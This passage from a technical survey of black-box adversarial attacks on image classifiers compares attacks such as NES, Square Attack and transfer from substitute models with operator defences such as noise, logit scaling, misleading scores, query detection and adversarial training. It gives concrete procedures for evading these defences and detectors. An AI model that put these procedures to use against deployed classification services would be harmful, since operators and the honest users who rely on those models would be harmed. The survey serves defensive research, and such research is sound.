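| LeBA, ResNet-152 substitute | Square Attack | 55% (ResNet-50 target) | 31% (Inception v3), −3% (VGG-16) |
| MCG + Square Attack, ResNet-50 substitute | Square Attack | 56% (WideResNet-50 target) | 41% (Inception v3) |

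CG-Attack lost about three quarters of its query saving when the substitutes and the target had learned different classes. This is the clearest sign that shared training data matters, although the different classes may have contributed as well as the different photographs. The Subspace Attack results are harder to interpret because the substitutes trained on the target's own 50,000 images also had at least five times as much data as the others. Replacing the target's training set with 10,000 images outside that set reduced the saving less than cutting those 10,000 images to 2,000 did, so the amount of data may matter as much as whether it is shared.

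Architecture matters too, as LeBA's results suggest, but it predicts transfer poorly. Zheng and colleagues tested 144 pairs of ImageNet networks from four families. ResNet and ConvNeXt use convolution, while ViT and Swin use self-attention, which relates distant parts of an image. Adversarial examples transferred reasonably well within each family but irregularly across families. ConvNeXt's examples transferred best to ResNet, as expected, since both use convolution, but transfer was also high between ConvNeXt and Swin, despite their different designs.

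A substitute's training method can matter more than its architecture. Zheng and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. With one of the transfer attacks, the best substitute for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, and the best substitute for the ordinary ConvNeXt-B was the ordinary Swin-B. In both cases, the best substitute shared the target's training method rather than its architecture. They attribute this to the spatial frequencies to which the networks respond. The adversarially trained networks relied mostly on frequencies that ordinary networks ignored, so a perturbation designed for one kind of network changed little that the other kind used.

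Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* that transfer often fails when the target differs from the substitute in architecture or training. They attribute this to differences in the networks' decision boundaries and internal representations of images.

Zheng and colleagues propose a direct measure of similarity, *Adversarial Divergence*. For each of two networks, they train a conditional flow like CG-Attack's to model the perturbations that fool that network, then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Pairs with a low divergence had high transfer rates. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this measure to choose substitutes or to fine-tune one until its weaknesses resemble the target's. But estimating the target's distribution requires querying it,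 and those queries would add to F.

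## What can the operator of a model do?

A query attack compares the scores a model gives to slightly different images, so an operator can defend the model by interfering with that comparison. The simplest way is to return fewer scores.

### Returning fewer scores

If a service returns only its top few labels, an attacker who wants it to classify the cat photograph as "fox" may never see a score for "fox". Ilyas and colleagues get around this by starting from a photograph that the service already classifies as a fox. Their *partial-information attack* moves this image towards the cat photograph while keeping "fox" among the returned labels:

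1. At first, each colour value may differ from the cat photograph by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The attacker uses NES to estimate the gradient of the "fox" score and takes a step that raises the score.
3. If "fox" drops out of the returned labels, the attacker tries a shorter step.
4. The attacker tightens the limit by 0.001 and repeats the process until the limit reaches the perturbation budget of 0.05. If no step keeps "fox" in the answer, the attacker loosens the limit and then tightens it more slowly.

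At these settings, the limit takes at least 450 rounds to fall from 0.5 to 0.05. With 50 queries per NES estimate, that is at least 22,500 queries, which helps explain why the median query count on Inception v3 was about four times as high when the attacker saw only the top class and its score.

If the service returns no scores, the attacker can build a stand-in score from the labels. Ilyas and colleagues query 50 copies of the image, each with random changes of up to 0.001 per value, and record how often the target label appears. If the target is "fox", an image well inside the fox region keeps that label in every copy, while one near the boundary loses it in some. Each stand-in score takes 50 queries, and the median number of queries per attack rose by a similar factor.

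Ilyas and colleagues also tried the partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision in 2018. The service returned a varying number of labels, up to ten per image. Its confidence values didn't add up to one and seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits, and Google published no full list of the classes. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced an image that looked like a group of skiers, but the service's top label for it was "dog", at 91% confidence. "Snow" was still on the list at 84%. This was a single example with a perturbation budget of 0.1, twice that of the Inception v3 tests, and the paper gives no query count.

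The later tests of TREMBA and BASES on the same service were untargeted and took fewer than ten queries per image on average. Both attacks did most of their computation on local models, so the missing scores made little difference. Google may have changed its model or its output since these tests.

Returning only labels also takes the scores away from honest users, who may need them to decide which predictions a person should check.

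### Adding noise to the image

An operator can keep returning scores but make small differences between them unreliable. Random noise defence (RND), which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds new random noise to the image in each query before the model classifies it, so two queries with the same image return slightly different scores.

The effect on gradient estimates is easy to calculate if the loss is roughly linear around the image, with a gradient of length G. A NES pair with a width of 0.001 typically produces a difference in loss of 0.002G. If the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every colour value, each measured loss shifts by a random amount of about 0.01G. The difference between two losses contains two such shifts, which together come to about √2 × 0.01G, or 0.014G, seven times the difference produced by the pair itself.

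The attacker can send each image several times and average the answers. Averaging n answers divides the noise by √n, because independent errors partly cancel. With n = 50, the noise falls from 0.014G to 0.002G, the same size as the signal, but the pair takes 100 queries instead of 2. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the signal would take n = 5,000, or 10,000 queries for one pair.

Besides averaging, the attacker can use a width of 0.01, which makes the signal ten times as large without extra queries but makes the estimate less local. NES already averages over many directions and steps, so much of the noise cancels during an ordinary attack.

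Dashtbani and colleagues tested RND on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The table also includes boundary defence, which adds noise to the logits, and their own method, random logit scaling. The attack columns give success rates.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
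| RND, noise 0.01 | 0.9 points | 97.0% | 53.2% | 64.5% | 85.9% |
| RND, noise 0.02 | 2.1 points | 83.8% | 53.3% | 52.2% | 75.5% |
| boundary defence | 2.2 points | 78.4% | 82.3% | 76.5% | 87.8% |
| random logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | none | 57.8% | 54.2% | 24.5% | 59.6% |
| random logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | none | 56.9% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 48.5% |

The weaker RND setting barely lowered the success rate of NES, although it raised the mean number of queries by about half. It affected SignHunter much more. SignHunter keeps or rejects each flip based on a single comparison, so one noisy answer can cause a lasting mistake.

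RND also makes the model less accurate for honest users, because the noise sometimes pushes their images across a decision boundary. Stronger noise does this more often.

### Scaling the logits at random

Random logit scaling changes the model's scores without reducing its accuracy. For every query, the operator draws a random positive factor m and multiplies all the logits by it before computing the probabilities. This changes the ratio of any two probabilities from p₁/p₂ to (p₁/p₂)^m. Because m is positive, the classes keep their order and the predicted label stays the same.

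The factor can easily hide an improvement. The next table shows the cat photograph's margin before and after the small change lowered it from 0.183 to 0.092.

| Factor m | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 1 (no defence) | 0.183 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.762 | 0.462 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 0.761 |

If the original gets a factor of 0.5 and the changed image a factor of 5, the margin appears to rise from 0.083 to 0.462, and a search attack rejects a helpful change. Wrongly accepting a change does more lasting damage, because once a search has accepted an image that got a very low factor, almost every later proposal looks worse and the search gets stuck. This is probably why Square Attacks against the widest range either succeeded almost at once or failed, with the successful ones averaging only 14 queries.

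The defence is much weaker against larger perturbations. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1 instead of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 93.6% of the ImageNet images when the factor ranged from 0.5 to 10, and on 86.9% when it ranged up to 1,000. The results also vary between tests. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the narrower range, Dashtbani and colleagues report a success rate of 59.9% on 1,000 test images but 69.3% on all 10,000, a larger difference than chance would normally produce.

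#### What happens to the confidence scores?

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Dashtbani and colleagues measured an error of 2.7% without a defence, 4.0% with factors from 0.5 to 10, and 4.5% with factors up to 1,000.

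A large loss of information can raise the calibration error by less than two points. The ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 95.53%, so a model that gave every answer a probability of 100% would have a calibration error of 4.47%, equal to its error rate. The widest range gives almost exactly this figure. In the cat example, the logits for "cat" and "dog" are only 0.4 apart, but any factor m above about 11.5 raises the probability of "cat" above 99%. If m is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1,000, about 99% of answers will show near certainty, and the operator will return little more than a label.

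Dashtbani and colleagues write that their method, random logit scaling, distorts the scores less than other randomised defences do. That was true on average for the narrower scaling range on CIFAR-10, where most predictions are already confident. Javeri and colleagues found the opposite on 1,000 ImageNet images, where the absolute changes to all the probabilities added up to an average of 0.33 with random logit scaling, 0.26 with noise on the logits and 0.11 with RND. Dashtbani and colleagues advise care where confidence matters, as in medical applications or in recognising images unlike the training data.

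#### Averaging the factor away

Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who averages several answers for each image. They added the averaging to Square Attack and ran it against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The columns show the number of answers averaged per image.

| Defence | 1 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND, noise 0.01 | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| random logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
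| random logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

Averaging the model's answers to repeated queries defeated RND almost completely and roughly doubled the attack's success rate against random logit scaling. It takes many more queries, because the attacker must send 10, 25 or 100 for each proposal. Averaging more answers doesn't always raise the success rate, partly because an attacker with a fixed query budget can then test fewer proposals.

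Plain averaging may also be a poor test of this defence. The same random factor multiplies every logit, so it cancels out of the ratio of two gaps between logits. In the original cat photograph, the gap between "cat" and "dog" is 0.4 and the gap between "cat" and "fox" is 2.0, a ratio of 0.2. After the first change, the ratio is about 0.105, whatever the factor. An attacker who receives every score unrounded could in principle detect this improvement from one answer per image, but rounding would often hide the smallest probabilities and prevent the calculation. Dashtbani and colleagues did not test this kind of attacker, so their results may overstate how much the random factor protects the model.

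### Returning misleading scores

Noise makes the attacker's comparisons unreliable, but an operator can also arrange for them to be wrong. Sizhe Chen and colleagues took this approach in 2022 with AAA (short for "adversarial attack on attackers"). The simplest version divides the possible values of the margin L, here measured between logits, into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope inside each one:

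returned margin = 2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With τ = 6, a true margin of 4 is returned as 2, and a true margin of 3 is returned as 3. An attacker who has reduced the true margin from 4 to 3 therefore sees the returned margin rise from 2 to 3 and undoes the change. The returned margin is positive whenever the true margin is, so the label doesn't change.

An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for changes that raise the returned margin. The second version of AAA therefore uses a wave, so that the returned margin moves in the same direction as the true margin in some places and in the opposite direction in others. The countermeasure described earlier, which reverses the search whenever it stalls, works against this version too. In Dashtbani and colleagues' test, it raised Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the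 mean number of queries also rose, from 115 to 2,946.

AAA has an advantage for honest users because it also optimises the logits for good calibration. It reduced the calibration error of the ResNet-18 from 2.7% to 2.2%. The optimisation takes up to 100 steps per answer, and the extra time could be a problem for systems that need immediate answers.

#### Dashed Line Defense

A wave has long stretches on which the returned margin moves steadily up or down, so an attacker can find out which way to go. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, break up these stretches. Their method also divides the margin into intervals, but each interval has two branches. If b is the lower end of the interval and r = L − b is the distance above it, the branches are

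upper: b + hτ + (1 − h)r

lower: b + hτ − hr

The upper branch slopes the right way and the lower one slopes the wrong way. The operator cuts the interval into thin strips and uses the two branches in turn. In most of Fu and colleagues' tests, τ is 6, h is 0.3 and each strip is a fiftieth of the interval. This gives, for example:

| True margin | Branch | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | upper | 3.86 |
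| 2.82 | lower | 0.95 |
| 2.70 | upper | 3.69 |
| 2.58 | lower | 1.03 |
| 0.66 | lower | 1.60 |

An attacker who moves from a true margin of 2.94 to 2.82 sees a large improvement and accepts the change. After that, the model returns a margin above 0.95 for every better image in the interval, including the one with a true margin of 0.66, which is close to success. The search stays where it is unless a single change produces a wrong label. Searching for higher margins doesn't help, because the attacker then gets trapped on the upper branch.

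Fu and colleagues prove a bound for a version that chooses the branch at random. Suppose the true margin starts at τ or above and no single proposal changes it by ε or more. If the upper branch has probability p, an ordinary search succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, even with unlimited queries. With τ = 6, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the bound is 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. With ε = 2, it is 25%. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 27.7% of images against a defended WideResNet-50, far more than the first figure, so many of the images it succeeded on must have started with a small margin or allowed large changes in it.

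The next table shows the accuracy after attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended WideResNet-50 had classified correctly. The attacks used an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. Besides the reversing attack, Fu and colleagues tested two that sometimes accept a worse score to escape a trap. One does this with a fixed probability, and the other, simulated annealing, does it less and less often.

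| Version of Square Attack | No defence | RND, noise 0.02 | AAA, reversed slope | AAA, wave | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| reversing | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| accepting worse scores at a fixed rate | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Since the attacker can choose the attack method, the fair way to compare the defences is by the lowest figure in each column. By that standard, Dashed Line Defense kept 60.9% accuracy, RND kept 53.1%, and the two versions of AAA kept 22.2% and 36.8%. Dashed Line Defense also came first on the two other networks in the test.

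However, simulated annealing, the attack that did best against Dashed Line Defense, is weak in general. It left the network with 58.1% accuracy without the defence and 60.9% with it, a difference of only 2.8 points. On the other two networks, the defence added 4.8 and 3.4 points. The 60.9% therefore reflects the weakness of the attack as much as the strength of the defence, and an attack that escapes the traps without losing as much speed could do considerably better.

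Dashed Line Defense needs only the scores and adds almost no computing time, but it can move the margin by as much as τ. If there are only two classes, the true margins of 2.94 and 2.82 in the example correspond to confidences of 95% and 94%, but the operator would return 98% and 72%. An honest user could therefore get very different confidences for two nearly identical photographs.

### Turning the gradient aside

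Dashed Line Defense changes the margin without regard to the image. Gradient Confusion Defense, the newest of these methods, uses the model's own gradients to decide how to change the scores. Javeri and colleagues describe what the operator should return as the solution to an optimisation problem. Let y be the model's true probabilities and ỹ the returned ones, and let f and f̃ be the margins computed from them. The operator chooses ỹ to

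minimise ∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x), subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ 0.5

The product is smallest when the gradient that the attacker can infer points away from the true gradient. The limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities. For example, changing "cat" from 0.90 to 0.65 and "dog" from 0.08 to 0.33 would reach the limit of 0.5, since each probability moves by 0.25.

The problem is circular because the best change to the scores depends on the gradient of scores that the operator hasn't chosen yet. Javeri and colleagues therefore assume that changing the image affects the returned logits in nearly the same way as the true ones. This lets the operator compute a target direction from the model and search for probabilities that come close to it. To save time on ImageNet, the search changes only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities, then rescales all 1,000 to add up to one. If the top label has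 changed, a last step restores it.

The following success rates are for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries.

| Defence | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| random logit scaling | 25.1% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| AAA, wave | 38.1% | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 28.1% | 30.7% | 14.5% |

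Gradient Confusion Defense had weaker results on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where it was less effective than AAA against two attacks. Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images against Gradient Confusion Defense and 26.7% against AAA, while SignHunter succeeded on 21.4% and 15.1%, respectively.

The distortion was also larger than the stated limit. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the sum of the absolute changes in probability averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25. The rescaling and label correction, which come after the optimisation, may explain the excess. On average, the defence moved 29% of the total probability between classes, about twice as much as AAA did. Javeri and colleagues do not report calibration error, so the effect on users who rely on the scores is unknown.

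The method's reported extra computing time is about 15%. That seems low, since computing a gradient usually takes at least as long as the prediction, and the operator then has to solve an optimisation problem. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which random logit scaling and Dashed Line Defense do not.

#### How strong is the evidence for it?

Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the returned scores. For ten ImageNet images, the average angle ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, and many were near 50. The probability that a small random step moves the true margin and the returned margin in opposite directions is the angle divided by 180 degrees. At 50 degrees, this is 28%, so a search still makes the right decision nearly three times out of four. Following the false gradient to lower the returned margin would also lower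 the true margin, because the angle is below 90 degrees.

Such errors alone would slow an attack but not stop it. The successful Square Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network averaged only 11 queries, compared with 112 without a defence. As with random logit scaling, this suggests that the search soon gets stuck on an image with a misleadingly good score.

Javeri and colleagues also claim to prove that the defence slows attacks based on gradient estimation, but their theorem shows only that the defence raises an upper limit on how large the loss gradient can still be after a number of steps. A higher limit weakens the attacker's guarantee without proving that the attack is slower. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the analysis behind RND, which derived upper bounds where it needed lower ones.

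The tests against adaptive attackers are weak too, because neither of the attacks tested takes account of how Gradient Confusion Defense chooses its scores. Javeri and colleagues ran the averaging and reversing versions of Square Attack on the ViT-B/16 and found success rates of 24.0% and 30.1%. They take the higher figure as the worst case, although ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.8% of images. Averaging over repeated queries can't help, because the defence always returns the same scores for the same image. Reversing was a response to the waves of AAA.

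The evidence for random logit scaling, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense comes mainly from the researchers who proposed them. Javeri and colleagues tested random logit scaling, but one of them, AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh, had helped develop it. Independent groups have tested only RND and AAA, and both were weaker against attackers who adapted to them.

### Recognising a series of similar queries

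An operator can also inspect the queries instead of changing the answers. Most query attacks send hundreds or thousands of versions of one image, while honest users rarely do. *Stateful detection* stores a compact fingerprint of each recent query and measures how close each new query is to the stored ones. If too many are nearly the same, the operator can block the account, slow it down or stop returning scores.

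Detecting repeated or similar queries works well together with adding noise to the model's answers. An attacker who averages 50 answers to reduce the noise has to send the same image 50 times or make tiny changes to it, and both produce a series of queries that is easy to spot. Dashtbani and colleagues mention easier detection as a further benefit of making attackers repeat their queries.

Attacks are hard to detect by looking for similar images because honest users send them too. A camera may upload several frames of the same scene, a program may repeat a request after a network error, and thousands of people may submit the same popular picture. A strict detector flags many of these requests, while a lenient one misses an attacker who changes the image a little more each time.

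Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce many false alarms. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.01% of honest queries and a typical account sends 100 queries a day. Each day, about 1% of honest accounts will trigger an alarm. If the service has 100,000 accounts and ten of them belong to attackers, the operator gets about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones. Blocking every flagged account would block about a hundred honest customers for each attacker. To make about half the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.0001% of honest queries.

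Attackers who know how such detectors work have made them less effective, so an operator can't assume that an undetected account is harmless. But Fu and colleagues point out that detection still forces attackers to save queries, even if this takes more computing time. Substitute and generative models allow attackers to do this.

### When most of the attack happens offline

An attacker with a good substitute model can make an adversarial example locally and submit it once, even if a defence stops every score-based attack without changing any labels. The attacker needs only the label as feedback, and random logit scaling, AAA, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense all leave it unchanged. Stateful detection has no similar queries to compare, because each image arrives only once.

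How much a defence that only changes scores protects a model depends on how often adversarial examples transfer to it from the attacker's substitutes. MCG's first perturbation fooled two ImageNet networks on most images, and such a defence would not have prevented this. It could only have hindered MCG's pixel search on the remaining images. The defence can help much more against targeted attacks, because few targeted examples transfer unless the attacker has many substitutes, including some closely related to the target, as in the BASES tests.

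If an adversarial example made on a substitute fails to transfer, the attacker can also continue without scores. A decision-based attack such as SignFlip often needs few queries when it starts from the substitute's perturbation. Distorting the scores therefore makes score-based attacks less attractive, but it can't make the target harder to attack than if it returned only labels.

RND is a partial exception, because its noise can change labels. An example that only just crosses the decision boundary may return to the correct class when the operator adds noise. The attacker can allow for this by continuing to perturb the example on the substitute until the wrong class leads by a clear margin. TREMBA's training already rewards such a margin.

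Withholding scores doesn't reliably prevent an attacker from training a substitute through queries. Zhang and colleagues' data-free method worked about as well with labels alone as with scores, and in DaST's test on a live service, labels worked better. Limiting the number of queries per account is more effective, since data-free training takes thousands to millions of them. A similarity detector may miss these queries because a good generator is designed to produce varied images.

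### Hardening the model

Only a change to the model itself makes adversarial examples harder to find for everyone. In *adversarial training*, the developer trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two levels:

minimise over the model's parameters: the average over training images of max L(x + δ, y)

The maximum covers every change δ within the perturbation budget. In practice, the developer runs a few steps of PGD on each image to find a change with a high loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image. With ten PGD steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual, since each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Answering a query takes no longer than before, and the operator can return unaltered scores.

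Fu and colleagues list lower accuracy on ordinary images and poor protection against unfamiliar attacks among the drawbacks of adversarial training. The second drawback can be serious. The diffusion attack of Chen, Cheng and colleagues, which sets no norm limit on changes to the pixels, fooled adversarially trained networks on most images.

Adversarial training helps against both query and transfer attacks, though not equally, when perturbations stay within the budget used in training. The RobustBlack tests showed that attackers with ordinary substitutes lose the most effectiveness. Attackers with adversarially trained substitutes recover part of that loss, so an operator who publishes a hardened model, or one closely related to it, gives up some of the protection.

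Ordinary training settings can have opposite effects on robustness to different attacks. Zimmer and Karame (2025) report in *Tuning for Two Adversaries* that a lower learning rate, meaning smaller updates to the parameters during training, made models more robust to transferred examples, while a higher one made them more robust to query attacks. An operator who tests against only one kind of attack may therefore choose settings that make the other easier.
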